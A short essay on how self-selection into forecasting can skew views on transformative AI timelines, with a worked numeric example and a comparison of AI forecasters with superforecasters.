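Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 computer scientists think transformative AI is near and 900 do not. If half of the first group and 5% of the second become AI forecasters, 50 forecasters will think it is near and 45 won't. About 53% of forecasters would then hold a view that only 10% of computer scientists share. The forecasters' majority view would reflect who chose the job more than how near transformative AI is. The same effect can produce a majority of sceptics among people who make a living by criticising AI companies.

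This explanation leaves out the possibility that people become convinced by studying the subject, in which case the majority view among forecasters reflects knowledge that other computer scientists lack. Comparing these forecasters with superforecasters can help separate the two explanations, because superforecasters earned their title by predicting political and economic events, not through an early belief in AI. Superforecasters underestimated recent progress more than AI experts did, which suggests that people with a special interest in AI brought useful knowledge as well as any bias.

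That comparison covers 18 months of benchmark scores and revenue. Nobody can yet score forecasts for the 2030s, which may depend more on early convictions and less on knowledge of current models. It is therefore reasonable to move the most committed forecasters' dates somewhat later to allow for selection, though how much later is a guess. Selection also weakens the evidence from professional critics who agree that AGI is far away.
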